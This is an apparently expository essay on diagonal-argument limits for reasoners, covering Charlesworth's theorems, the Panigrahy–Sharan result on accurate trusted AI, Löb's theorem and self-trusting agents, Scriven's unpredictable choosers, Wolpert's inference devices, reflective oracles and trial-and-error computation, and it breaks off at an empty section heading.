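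The second case needs a premise that is not in Knuth's remark. Knuth asked only for an algorithm, and E might have written S. Charlesworth also requires E to comprehend the algorithm, noting that developers do not meet the criterion merely by building a program that learns from data. That requirement is reasonable, but Charlesworth then treats a correct answer about S′ as necessary for full comprehension of S.

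I think this is a poor test. A woman who knows that S reproduces her answers can understand exactly how S′ works and why she can't give the right answer about it. The rock also fails the test, and so would a person who had never seen S, so failing it doesn't distinguish someone who has studied the program from someone who knows nothing about it.

The conclusion also applies only to *self*-comprehension. Let S be a program that reproduces Alice's answers. Bob may be able to read S, work out what Alice answers about S′, and give the right answer himself. Alice may be able to do the same for a program that reproduces Bob's answers. So the argument does not show that people cannot comprehend one another.

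Extending the limit to humanity requires treating all humans as a single agent with one official answer. Suppose that whoever speaks first answers for the group, and let S now reproduce the group's answers. Alice quickly says that S′ halts. Bob, who is slower, then works out from her answer that S′ loops. The group has given the wrong answer even though Bob knows the right one.

### The case for the theorem

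Charlesworth's main argument for the COAT theorem is that it is a theorem, while Gödel had only a conjecture. Gödel's statement, published only after his death, uses terms with no mathematical definition, such as "the human mind" and "evident axioms". The COAT theorem is instead about functions and Turing machines. It doesn't assume that the agent is consistent, that it reasons only by deduction, or that a program could list the theorems of its formal system.

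Charlesworth adds that Turing and Feferman both recognised the problem of assuming infallibility, but neither suggested that a theorem could avoid it. The closest earlier result discussed in the 2019 paper is Kleene's generalisation of Gödel's theorem. It covers systems that need not include PA, but applying it to people requires assuming that they are right whenever they conclude that a program never halts.

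The COAT theorem avoids these assumptions, and its terms are much clearer than Gödel's. But it avoids them by replacing a problem that no human proof could settle with a question that one agent fails to answer correctly.

Charlesworth also defends the theorem's value by observing that a person's degrees of belief in its two assertions should add up to at least 1. Someone who is 30% confident that no software could reproduce a particular mathematician's answers should be at least 70% confident that she fails to answer some halting problem correctly. But people make mistakes and leave questions unanswered, so we should be almost certain of the second assertion anyway, and the rule then permits almost any degree of belief in the first.

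Gödel's disjunction is more demanding, because it is far from obvious that some problem is beyond every possible human proof. Anyone who denies that such a problem exists, as Gödel did, has to conclude that the mind surpasses every machine.

Charlesworth also points out that Gödel's and Turing's theorems may have seemed narrow when they were new, and that later results such as Rice's theorem showed how far the limits extend. Charlesworth leaves open whether there are broader theorems about fallible agents. *Computing Reviews*, a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery, listed the 2016 article among that year's notable books and articles. The 2019 paper is labeled a prepublication draft. Neither paper appears to have received a published reply.

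## Systems that are accurate and trusted to be accurate

Charlesworth's theorems allow every agent and program to make mistakes. A newer theorem considers systems that are accurate, meaning they never err, and systems that are trusted, meaning people believe they never err. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California proved that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner at once. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 symposium on responsible computing.

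### The three definitions

An AI system, in this theorem, takes an instance of a task and either answers it or abstains, for example by outputting "don't know". It may use randomness, and it need not prove its answers. The other terms have these meanings:

- A system is *accurate* if, on every instance, it answers correctly or abstains. If a randomised system gives an answer with any probability above zero, that answer must be correct.
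- A set of people *trust* a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system is a *human-level reasoning system* if, for every instance to which a human has a provably correct solution, the system solves that instance with some probability above zero.

A system can be accurate without being trusted, because nobody has the tools to show that it never errs. People can also trust an inaccurate system, perhaps because they tested it too little. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to rest on proofs, tests or both.

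The third definition is very strict in one way, since a system that misses a single instance fails it, but very lax in another. A system that answers "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin has a 50% chance of solving any yes-or-no problem, so it counts as a human-level reasoner on such tasks even though it is not accurate. A system that always outputs "don't know" is accurate and deserves trust, but is not human-level.

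### The Gödel program

The first task is program verification. A program is well-behaved if it halts on every input, and a system S must answer "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". Suppose for now that S is deterministic and always halts. Panigrahy and Sharan consider this program:

```
goedel_program:
    run S on the text of goedel_program
    if the answer is "well-behaved": loop forever
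    otherwise: halt
```

This program is a variant of the diagonal program, so the answer "well-behaved" would be wrong. An accurate S therefore gives another answer, and the program halts. "Not well-behaved" would then be false, so S must answer "don't know". Anyone who assumes that S is accurate can use this argument to prove that the program halts.

In this simple case, the person doesn't need to trust S, because trust only saves her the time it takes to run `goedel_program`. S always finishes, so she can run the program and see that it halts. Another piece of software could do the same.

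### Checking a record of the run

If S might run forever, `goedel_program` might wait forever for its answer, and the argument breaks down. The general proof gets around this by using traces. A trace is a complete record of a finished run, step by step, including the results of any random choices. The new program, G, takes as input a program P and a text T that may or may not be a trace:

```
G(P, T):
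    if T is not a valid trace of S examining P: return 0
    if T does not end with "well-behaved": return 0
    if (P, T) is not a valid input for P: return 0
    run P on (P, T) and return its output with "Not" in front
```

G never runs S. It only checks whether each step in T is one that S could have taken, which takes finitely many steps.

If S is accurate, G halts on every input. G reaches its last line only when T records that S called P well-behaved. In that case, since S is accurate, P halts on every input, including (P, T), so G halts too.

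But an accurate S can never call G well-behaved. Suppose it did, and let T* be the trace of that run. When G receives the input (G, T*), all three checks pass, and the last line runs G on (G, T*), which is the same computation. If G returned an output, that output would have to equal itself with "Not" in front, which is impossible for a finite text. So G never returns anything on this input, and S was wrong to call it well-behaved.

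Panigrahy and Sharan state this second step as a lemma that S can never output "well-behaved" for G, without assuming that S is accurate. The lemma is too strong without that assumption. A system that outputs "well-behaved" for every program also does so for G, and this leads to no contradiction, because G calls itself forever and never produces an output that could contradict the answer. The theorem still holds because it assumes that S is accurate.

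Using traces also extends the argument to randomised systems. A finished run makes only finitely many random choices, so its trace has a probability above zero. If even one possible trace ended with "well-behaved" for G, S would be inaccurate. An accurate randomised system therefore has no chance of certifying G. S can be any program, including a large language model.

Trust matters more for G than it did for `goedel_program`. Nobody can find out whether G halts on every input by running it, because there are infinitely many inputs. The assumption that S is accurate also has to cover more programs. For `goedel_program`, it was enough that S did not wrongly certify that one program. But G can run any program that S certifies, so a false certificate for an unrelated program could make G loop.

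### What people prove about G

People who follow this argument prove that if S is accurate, then G halts on every input. If they trust S, they add the premise that S is accurate and conclude that G halts. S may be able to prove that conditional too, since the proof takes only a few lines, but it lacks the premise.

Lucas and Penrose relied on a similar premise, that the mathematician's own reasoning is consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan state their premise openly and claim less, since they do not argue that people surpass every AI system. The person in their theorem needs to trust only S's reasoning, not her own.

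If the trust is misplaced, the human proof fails. Suppose that S has passed a million tests but wrongly calls G well-behaved. People who trust S will reach the same wrong conclusion. The system's answer should alarm them, because their own argument implies that an accurate S never gives that answer, but they might take it as confirmation.

Two of the definitions also don't match. A human-level system has to match every "provably correct" human solution, but trust is only an assumption. If people may use unproved assumptions in their proofs, someone could assume Goldbach's conjecture and "prove" that a search for a counterexample never halts. If the conjecture is true, an accurate system that abstained on this program would fail to be human-level merely because it did not match a lucky assumption. A system could also lose its human-level status because one person started trusting it, without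 any change in the system.

Suppose people must prove that S is accurate, say in PA. The argument about G is elementary, so PA then proves that G is well-behaved. S does not certify G, so it misses something that PA can prove. So if an accurate system certifies every program that PA proves to be well-behaved, PA cannot prove that the system is accurate. In this form, the result is close to Gödel's second theorem, and it applies to proofs in PA whether people or machines write them.

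A second system, S₂, could also have the accuracy of S as an axiom. It could then certify G as easily as people can, and the axiom is true if S is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that S₂ has a Gödel program of its own. They are right, so adding such an axiom never produces a system that escapes the theorem. But to certify that program, people have to assume that S₂ is accurate, and a third system could have that assumption as an axiom. At each stage, a person or system with the extra premise can certify a program that the system without it cannot.

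*The Unprovability of Consistency* describes a similar series, which starts with ZFC (ZF with one more standard axiom) and repeatedly adds the claim that the system so far is consistent. Even the system that combines all these extensions cannot prove its own consistency, so the series continues from there. Anyone who accepts that ZFC is sound has reason to accept each extension, but a proof-searching program can use any of them too.

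Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem lets the decider S be wrong about infinitely many programs, but the agent must be able to prove, for every program, whether S errs on it. In Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, S must never err, but people only have to assume this. Neither theorem requires the agent or people to be right about unrelated matters. The central step of the two proofs is nearly the same, except that when S makes no error on its diagonal program, Charlesworth's agent has to prove this, while Panigrahy and Sharan's people assume it.

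### Planning, graphs and harmful programs

Panigrahy and Sharan adapt the argument to the question of whether a program halts on one particular input. They use the diagonal program of S, called N. If S is accurate, it either abstains on N or runs forever, so N never halts.

This question can be turned into a planning problem, where the task is to find moves that lead from a start state to a goal state or prove that there are none. The states are the configurations of N, each move is one step of its computation, and the goal is to halt. An accurate S cannot report that the goal is unreachable, although people who trust S can prove that it is. The planning problem is unusual because every state has only one legal move.

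In a second version, a plan does exist. This version uses a program like `goedel_program` and needs the assumption that S always finishes. The plan is to keep making the only available move.

Graph reachability is the problem of determining whether a path leads from one point of a finite graph to another. A short program can describe an enormous graph by listing the neighbours of any given point. Turing's theorem sets no limit here, because S could explore the whole graph, but there is a limit on how quickly S can answer.

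To prove it, Panigrahy and Sharan choose a number T and write a program that runs S to determine whether the program itself halts within T steps. The program halts if S answers no, and loops otherwise. If S answers no within T − c steps, where c is the small fixed number of steps the program needs to read the answer and stop, then the program halts within T steps and the answer is wrong. An accurate S must therefore abstain or run for almost T steps.

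If T is a trillion, S needs nearly a trillion steps, while a person who trusts S needs only a short argument whose length hardly depends on T. This version may matter more in practice than the others, because real systems have limited time. But a second system that assumed S was accurate could use the same short argument.

The construction used for the version of Rice's theorem for fallible programs also extends the theorem to other properties of what programs do. One example is harmlessness, meaning that a program never enters certain forbidden states. Suppose a program runs S on itself and enters a forbidden state if and only if S calls it harmless. An accurate S cannot call it harmless, so the program is harmless. S must always halt, and it must not enter a forbidden state while it runs, because the program would then enter that state too.

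### Calibrated answers

Accuracy forbids even one error in a billion answers. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore also consider systems whose answers are only roughly right on average. They call a randomised system S *calibrated* if the following hold for every program P and input:

- If S answers "halts" with probability p > 0, the probability that P halts is between p − 0.25 and p + 0.25.
- If S answers "does not halt" with probability p > 0, the probability that P does not halt is between p − 0.25 and p + 0.25.

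P may use randomness too, so its probability of halting can be anything from 0 to 1. S meets both conditions if it always abstains.

This definition of calibration concerns how often S would give each answer if we asked the same question repeatedly. S states no probabilities, so the definition differs from the usual one, under which a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she states a 70% chance.

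Panigrahy and Sharan present calibration as a relaxation of accuracy, but an accurate randomised system can fail to be calibrated. Suppose a program halts, and S answers "halts" 30% of the time and "don't know" 70% of the time. S is never wrong, but it is not calibrated, because the program's probability of halting is 1, which is not between 0.05 and 0.55. To be calibrated, S would have to answer "halts" at least 75% of the time or never.

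The theorem is that if S is calibrated and always halts, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, yet S abstains on it with probability 1. The program, R, takes no input:

```
R:
    run S on the text of R many times
    judge whether S answers "halts" more or less than half the time
    if more: loop forever
    if less: halt
```

To judge this reliably, R uses a method from research on slot machines. The method plays two machines until it identifies, with at least 99% confidence, which one pays out more often. In R, one machine is a fair coin and the other is S, where an answer of "halts" counts as a payout. Each play finishes because S always halts.

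If S answers "halts" exactly half the time, the two machines are tied, and the method usually runs forever. No finite number of plays can distinguish a rate of exactly 0.5 from rates slightly above or below it, so if the method often stopped at 0.5, it would often stop with the wrong verdict at one of those nearby rates. Panigrahy and Sharan show that the method stops with probability at most 0.1 in a tie.

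Let p be the probability that S answers "halts" about R. There are four cases:

| p | Probability that R halts | Probability that calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | at most 0.01 | more than 0.25 |
| exactly 0.5 | at most 0.1 | at least 0.25 |
| above 0 but below 0.5 | at least 0.99 | less than 0.75 |
| 0 | at least 0.99 | no requirement |

The first three cases contradict calibration, so p is 0 and R halts with probability at least 0.99. People who assume that S is calibrated can prove this, but S never answers "halts".

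The proof excludes only the answer "halts", so it does not quite establish that S abstains on R with probability 1. S could still answer "does not halt" 20% of the time. This would not violate calibration, because the true probability that R does not halt is at most 0.01, which is within 0.25 of 0.2. S would still never give the right answer, which is enough to show that S is not human-level.

The same argument works with any tolerance below 0.4 in place of 0.25. It cannot work with a tolerance of 0.5, because a system could then count as calibrated by answering "halts" half the time about every program, without analyzing any of them.

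### A system that trusts itself

People certify that G is well-behaved by assuming that S is accurate. S can be given the same assumption as an axiom, and the axiom can refer to S with the axiom already included, because a program can obtain its own text. But if S draws the obvious conclusions from the axiom, it derives and outputs the false answer that G is well-behaved, so adding the axiom makes S inaccurate and the axiom untrue.

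S could avoid the error by never completing the short proof about G. It could then output "S is accurate" and be right. A proof system can't omit the proof's conclusion, because it contains everything that follows from its axioms.

Löb's theorem determines how far a proof system can trust itself. Let F be a formal system that includes PA and has a computably enumerable set of theorems. For any sentence A, let Prov(A) be the arithmetical sentence that F proves A. The theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, is:

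> If F proves Prov(A) → A, then F proves A.

The sentence Prov(A) → A means that if F proves A, then A is true. One can read it as F trusting itself about A. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) uses this reading and concludes that a proof system can trust itself only about statements it can already prove.

To prove the theorem, assume that F proves Prov(A) → A, and let L be a program that searches F for a proof of "if L halts, then A" and halts if it finds one. Then:

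1. If L halts, F proves "if L halts, then A", because L has found the proof.
2. If L halts, F also proves that L halts, by following the finite run. So if L halts, F proves A.
3. F can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves "if L halts, then Prov(A)".
4. By assumption, F proves Prov(A) → A. It therefore proves "if L halts, then A".
5. That is the sentence L is searching for, so L finds a proof and halts.
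6. F proves that L halts and, by step 4, proves A.

The textbook proof in *The Unprovability of Consistency* uses a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then A" instead of a program. The proof resembles Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. In Löb's theorem, "provable" replaces "true", and the assumption Prov(A) → A supplies the step from provability to truth.

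Gödel's second theorem follows directly from Löb's theorem. When A is 0 = 1, Prov(A) → A is equivalent to the consistency of F, since 0 = 1 is false. If F proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove 0 = 1. Löb's theorem also answers Leon Henkin's 1952 question of whether F proves a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. F does prove such a sentence, because it proves that the sentence is true if provable.

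### Relying on an assistant or a successor

Löb's theorem creates a problem for a machine that may act only on what it has proved. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes several cases, mostly adapted from work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In one, a machine M reasons in a system F and may take some action only after proving a sentence A. To save time, M builds an assistant that also reasons in F and reports when it has proved A.

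Once the assistant reports success, M knows that F proves A. But M needs A itself, and by Löb's theorem it cannot have a general proof that whatever F proves is true. It has to get the assistant's proof and check every line, although it already knows that the proof will pass. The same problem can arise without an assistant, when M has a short proof that F proves A but the proof of A itself is too long to write out.

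M's designers can solve both problems by letting M act whenever it proves either A or Prov(A). Two other problems remain. M might prove "A or Prov(A)" without being able to prove either part. M might also need to prove a claim about all numbers when it can prove only that F has a separate proof of the claim for each number.

The second difficulty also arises in set theory. ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes, it can even prove that it has such a proof for every finite set. A contradiction in ZFC would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC is consistent if every finite set of its axioms is. But by Gödel's second theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

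Weaver proposes adding a predicate, "assertible", which applies to a sentence if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The extended system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. It avoids contradiction because it has no axiom that whatever is assertible is true, and it does not assume, for every sentence about assertibility, that either the sentence or its negation holds. If M proves "A or Prov(A)", it can now derive that A is assertible, and the designers can permit it to act on that.

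This works for arithmetical sentences if F is sound, because Weaver proves that the extended system then never derives "A is assertible" for a false arithmetical sentence A. But M still cannot infer A from "A is assertible". Instead, the designers give M a rule that it may act on assertible sentences, which is safe only if F is sound.

M could also build a successor that reasons in a weaker system. A machine that uses second-order arithmetic can prove that the arithmetical theorems of PA are true, so it can rely on a successor that uses PA. That successor would have to give its own successor a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

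The difficulty extends to beliefs. In the standard logic of belief, an agent believes every theorem of the logic and everything that follows from her beliefs, believes that she has the beliefs she has, and never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that Löb's theorem applies to her beliefs if she can also consider sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then A". She believes that she believes no contradiction, because this is a theorem of the logic. By Löb's theorem, she then believes a contradiction. The result is even worse in the standard logic of knowledge, where she knows every sentence. Actual people avoid this because they do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

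Löb's theorem need not hold for agents that reason with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some results for agents that choose whatever action has the highest expected utility. They count an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self. One result is that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its success depends only on what it does, not on how it reaches its decisions, and if its separate decisions do not undermine one another. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the second condition comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

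## Programs that consult the reasoner and do the opposite

A halting oracle is a hypothetical agent that correctly answers every halting question about ordinary programs. Turing's theorem shows that no program can do this, so nobody can write the diagonal program that contains a copy of the oracle. Charlesworth's theorems do not limit the oracle either. In the Comprehensibility Theorem, the decider that fails has to be a program, and the COAT theorem holds trivially for an agent whose answers no software reproduces.

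Yet four lines are enough to defeat the oracle, provided that the program can ask it a question:

```
defy:
    ask the agent "does defy halt?"
    if the answer is "halts": loop forever
    if the answer is "does not halt": halt
```

An ordinary Turing machine cannot run `defy`, because it has no instruction for consulting the halting oracle. An oracle machine is a Turing machine with one extra instruction, which sends a question to the oracle and reads the answer in a single step. The halting oracle is correct about every program that lacks this instruction, but `defy` uses the instruction, so the oracle need not be correct about `defy`.

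A person could also take the oracle's place, with `defy` emailing her its question. As in the lemma about diagonal programs, she either answers wrongly or doesn't answer. The same is true of any agent that `defy` consults, whether or not a computer could imitate it and however often it is wrong about other programs.

### Cantor's argument without computable rules

The diagonal argument behind Turing's theorem works for uncomputable functions as well as computable ones. Let A be any function that gives "yes" or "no" for each pair of natural numbers, and define d(x) as the opposite of A(x, x). Then d differs from every row of the table of A's values, even if no program computes A or d.

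Whether the argument limits A depends on what the rows are supposed to describe. If they describe ordinary programs and A is uncomputable, there may be no program that behaves like d, and A can be right about all of them. But a machine that can consult A can behave like d by looking up A(x, x) and reversing it. This gives the oracle form of the halting theorem:

> Let A be any function from natural numbers to natural numbers. No machine with oracle A correctly determines, for every machine with oracle A and every input, whether that machine halts on that input.

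The proof is the same as for ordinary programs. Suppose a machine M with oracle A could decide whether any given machine with oracle A halts. The diagonal program built from M consults A whenever M does, so it is also a machine with oracle A, and M cannot answer correctly about it.

A stronger oracle B can decide whether any machine with oracle A halts. But B cannot do this for all machines that can consult B, and the same limit applies to every stronger oracle.

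*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) reports that the vast majority of the deductive limits it surveys rest on a theorem by the mathematician William Lawvere that generalises Cantor's argument. Lawvere's version shows that the argument needs an operation that changes every possible answer. Taking the opposite does this when the only answers are "halts" and "does not halt". If the operation leaves any answer unchanged, the contradiction disappears.

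### Choosers who defy predictions

Philosophers discussed a human version of `defy` when they asked whether a deterministic world must be predictable. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predicting machine is itself a physical system and cannot predict all of its own future. In 1960 Donald MacKay argued that someone who has not yet decided is not obliged to believe a forecast of her decision based on the state of her brain, because believing it would change that state.

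Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, added a chooser who wants to prove the predictor wrong. The predictor P tries to infer which of two or more options the chooser C will take. Scriven assumes that C is rational and cares more about falsifying P's prediction than about which option she gets. C also knows what information P has and can work out what that information implies about her choice before she has to choose.

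Suppose P's information correctly implies that C will turn left. C also works this out and turns right, which is a contradiction. So the information is either partly false or implies no particular choice. P doesn't have to announce the prediction, since C can reconstruct it. C doesn't have to be human either, because, as Scriven notes, the motive to defy predictions is simple to program into a computer.

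In a deterministic world, complete information about C implies what she will do, so C cannot work out everything that this information implies before she chooses. Lewis and Richardson explained why in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). P and C each have to predict the result of the other's calculation, so the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven's argument requires amounts of calculation that let both finish, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that such amounts exist. For example, if both are programs that simulate each other, neither ever finishes.

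Without that assumption, Scriven's argument shows that for every predictor there is a chooser it cannot predict, not that a single chooser defeats every predictor. Similarly, each proposed halting decider fails on its own diagonal program, but no single program defeats them all. Scriven's comparison with Gödel's theorem also fits the weaker claim, because Gödel found a new unprovable sentence for each system rather than one sentence that no system can prove.

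Lewis and Richardson argue that if C can calculate for as long as necessary, so can P. When both have unlimited time, either both finish, which is the assumption Lewis and Richardson reject, or neither does.

Their objection depends on C having to reconstruct the prediction. If P tells C what it is, C needs almost no calculation to do the opposite. So an announced prediction fails even against a very simple chooser such as `defy`, which only has to read the agent's reply.

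### What an outsider can know

A third person can predict C. If she knows that P will announce "left", she knows that C will turn right, and she is correct as long as C does not receive her prediction and do the opposite of that instead. P can also say "left" to C while being certain that C will turn right.

P cannot give C a true prediction. In *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, Syrakos (2024) concludes that the paradox shows only the obvious fact that nobody can predict something while acting to make the prediction false. This seems right for a single system that does both. When P and C are separate, P need not be designed to make its prediction fail, but the prediction does fail if P has to reveal it to C.

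Scriven also points out that C can falsify at most n − 1 predictors if she has n options. A program has only two options, halting or not halting, so if it consults Alice and Bob and they disagree, one of them is right.

Some announced predictions come true even though they influence the outcome. Scriven discusses a result by the economist Herbert Simon, who showed that a pollster can sometimes allow for the effect of a published forecast on the vote. Suppose that a candidate's share falls steadily from 52% to 47% as the published forecast of it rises from 0% to 100%. A forecast of about 49.5% then comes true. If his share is instead 47% when the forecast has him winning and 52% when it has him losing, every forecast of the winner is wrong. In the first case the vote changes gradually with the forecast, so the two must be equal at some point. In the second the vote jumps when the forecast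 crosses 50%, so it may never equal the forecast.

### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved limits of this kind for anything that predicts, observes or remembers. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on U:

- The setup function X describes how the device is set up in each history.
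- The conclusion function Y gives the device's answer, "yes" or "no", and each answer occurs in at least one history.

The device could be a computer, an astronomer with a telescope, or an oracle. Let Γ be a function on U that takes at least two values. For example, Γ could be tomorrow's weather in Paris. The device *infers* Γ if, for each value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history with X = x, the device answers "yes" if and only if Γ = γ. One setup might guarantee a correct answer to "Will it rain?", and another to "Will it snow?"

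Wolpert proves that for every device there is a two-valued function that the device does not infer. One such function is the device's own answer. To infer it, the device would need a setup in which it answers "yes" exactly when its answer is "no", which is impossible.

The question can be about the future. Suppose that the universe is deterministic and a computer has to give its answer at noon. Each possible state of the universe at noon in which it answers "no" leads to a particular state at one o'clock. The computer is asked whether the universe will be in one of those later states at one o'clock. The correct answer is "yes" if and only if the computer says "no", so no way of programming it guarantees a correct answer, even if its program contains the answer. Wolpert concludes that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to claim that someone with enough knowledge of the present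 could unerringly predict the future. But Wolpert also proves that for every function there is some device that infers it, so a different device may be able to answer this question correctly.

One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion. Wolpert calls two devices *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. He proves that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other.

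Two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a device with a switch and a lamp that lights up for "yes". If Alice's device infers Bob's, some position of her switch makes her lamp match his. If Bob's device infers hers, some position of his switch makes his lamp the opposite of hers. Because the devices are distinguishable, both switches can be in these positions at once, and the lamps would have to be both the same and different.

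The theorem fails if Alice and Bob share one switch. Suppose the lamps always agree when the switch is up and always differ when it is down. Each lamp then gives the correct answer to "Is the other lamp on?" when the switch is up and to "Is the other lamp off?" when it is down. The devices therefore infer each other, but Alice and Bob cannot choose their questions independently.

Wolpert also proves that no two devices can *strongly* infer each other, even if they are not distinguishable. One device strongly infers another if, for each setup of the other device and each of the two questions about its conclusion, it has a setup that forces the other into that setup and gives the right answer. If Alice's and Bob's devices strongly inferred each other, we could choose a setup of Bob's that makes their answers differ, and then a setup of Alice's that forces Bob's into that setup and makes the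 answers agree, which is a contradiction.

A device also cannot correctly check every other device for errors. Suppose Alice's device answers whether Bob's is right, and Bob's copies that answer in response to a question whose true answer is always "no". If Alice's device answers "yes", Bob's does too and is wrong, but if hers answers "no", his is right. Her device is therefore mistaken either way. This limit applies to fallible devices too, since Bob's is itself wrong whenever Alice's answers "yes".

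### Silence and hidden answers

Wolpert's devices always answer, but an agent facing `defy` can stay silent. `defy` then never halts, and the agent makes no error but does not say so. A programmer can make silence less safe by having `defy` halt if no reply arrives within a day. An agent that intends to stay silent can then know that `defy` will halt, but it cannot correctly tell `defy` so before the deadline.

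A mathematician could also answer correctly by putting her answer where the program cannot read it. She could email "halts" to `defy` and write "does not halt" on a note in a sealed envelope. `defy` would do the opposite of the email and run forever, so the note would be correct. In Charlesworth's model only her first official answer counts, so the email would have to be unofficial.

Hiding an answer protects an uncomputable agent better than it protects a program. If the agent is a program, a diagonal program can run a copy of it to find the answer, then do the opposite. No program can run a copy of a halting oracle, so a program that cannot query the oracle cannot reliably do the opposite of the oracle's answer.

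### Oracles that answer at random

An agent can also give the program an answer without the usual contradiction if it randomises and the question is about a probability. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, developed this idea. Their machines can toss coins and consult an oracle O, whose own answers may be random. Each question names a machine M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may consult O too, but it must halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1. The oracle is *reflective* if it follows these rules:

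- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, O answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, O answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer either way, with any odds.

Now let M be a machine that tries to defy O:

```
M:
    ask O "does M output 1 with probability above 0.5?"
    if the answer is 1: output 0
    if the answer is 0: output 1
```

Let q be the probability that O answers 1, so M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 0.5, O would always answer 1, so 1 − q would be 0, a contradiction. If 1 − q were below 0.5, O would always answer 0, so 1 − q would be 1, also a contradiction. Therefore q = 0.5. O answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, as the third rule permits, and M outputs 1 half the time.

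Suppose we try to exploit O's randomness by having M call O twice and output 0 only if both answers are 1. The calls are independent, so if each returns 1 with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q². This equals 0.5 when q is about 0.71, so O can return 1 about 71% of the time and still satisfy the rules.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can obey the rules for all such machines at once. They start with a guess at how likely O is to give each answer and how likely each machine is to output 1, then use the rules to correct it. A guess that needs no correction gives a reflective oracle. In Simon's problem, a jump in the vote could mean that no forecast comes true. O's answer also jumps, from 0 to 1, as M's probability of outputting 1 passes p, but when that probability equals p, the rules let O answer 1 with any probability. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point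 theorem then guarantees that a guess needing no correction exists.

The game of Matching Pennies has the same structure. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code, they cannot both predict correctly and respond in their own interest, because whichever player was about to lose would switch. A halting oracle doesn't help, because its answers aren't guaranteed to be correct for players who consult it.

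Each player in effect asks a reflective oracle whether heads has the higher expected payoff, and plays heads or tails according to the answer. The first player wants to match the second's choice and the second wants to differ from the first's, so the only consistent result is that both play heads with probability 0.5. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that such players always reach a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to players who know neither the game nor their opponents' strategies.

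The oracle succeeds because the question is about a probability, and the oracle is right that M outputs 1 half the time. If we read each answer that M receives as a prediction of M's next output, the original defier makes that prediction wrong every time.

O also does not solve the halting problem. Fallenstein and colleagues extend the rules to machines that may run forever. O must answer 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Otherwise, O may give either answer. Suppose that M asks O whether M outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, loops forever if the answer is 1, and outputs 1 if the answer is 0. O can answer 1 every time, because M then never outputs anything and neither rule applies. An answer of 1 therefore does not show that a machine will halt.

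## Reasoners that revise their answers or give probabilities

Most of the agents described so far have only one chance to answer. A program that can take back its answers can do what no decider can, which is to be right in the end about every halting question. In this example, P stands for a program together with its input:

```
guess(P):
    answer "does not halt"
    run P
    if P stops: change the answer to "halts"
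```

If P never halts, the first answer is right and `guess` never changes it. If P halts, `guess` corrects its answer once, after finitely many steps.

This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because nobody can tell in general whether the current answer is final. "Halts" is always final, but "does not halt" may only mean that P hasn't stopped yet. A program that could tell when `guess` had given its last answer would solve the halting problem.

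Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, studied programs that may change their answer any finite number of times, as long as the last answer is right. E. Mark Gold published the same idea in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Putnam stressed that even after such a program reaches the right answer, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". According to *Discrete Transfinite Computation* (2014), this uncertainty is what takes the method beyond the computable. The power does not come from the program that produces the guesses. Gold showed, according to *Computing in the Limit* (2013), that the method can solve the same problems even if that program is primitive recursive, which roughly means that it may use only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start.

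A diagonal program cannot make `guess` settle on a wrong answer. Suppose P′ runs `guess` on P′ itself and does the opposite of the answer. `guess` first answers "does not halt", so P′ halts. `guess` then changes its answer to "halts", which is correct, and P′ cannot respond because it has already stopped.

In Charlesworth's model, only the first answer counts, so `guess` is the same agent as the decider that always answers "does not halt". The model therefore excludes this example of what Turing thought a machine might gain from being allowed to make mistakes.

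### How many changes a question needs

Some questions need more than one change of answer. To decide whether program P halts and program Q runs forever, a program can start with "no", switch to "yes" if P halts first, and switch back to "no" if Q halts later. Putnam proved that a fixed number of changes is enough exactly when the question combines finitely many questions like "does this program halt?" using "and", "or" and "not".

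For other questions, no fixed number of changes is enough. One example is whether an odd number of the programs in a list of n halt. A trial-and-error program can start with "no" and change its answer whenever one of them halts. But the n programs could be written to halt one at a time, each when the current answer is right, which makes that answer wrong. Any method that is right in the end must therefore change its answer at least n times on such a list.

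### A question that revision cannot settle

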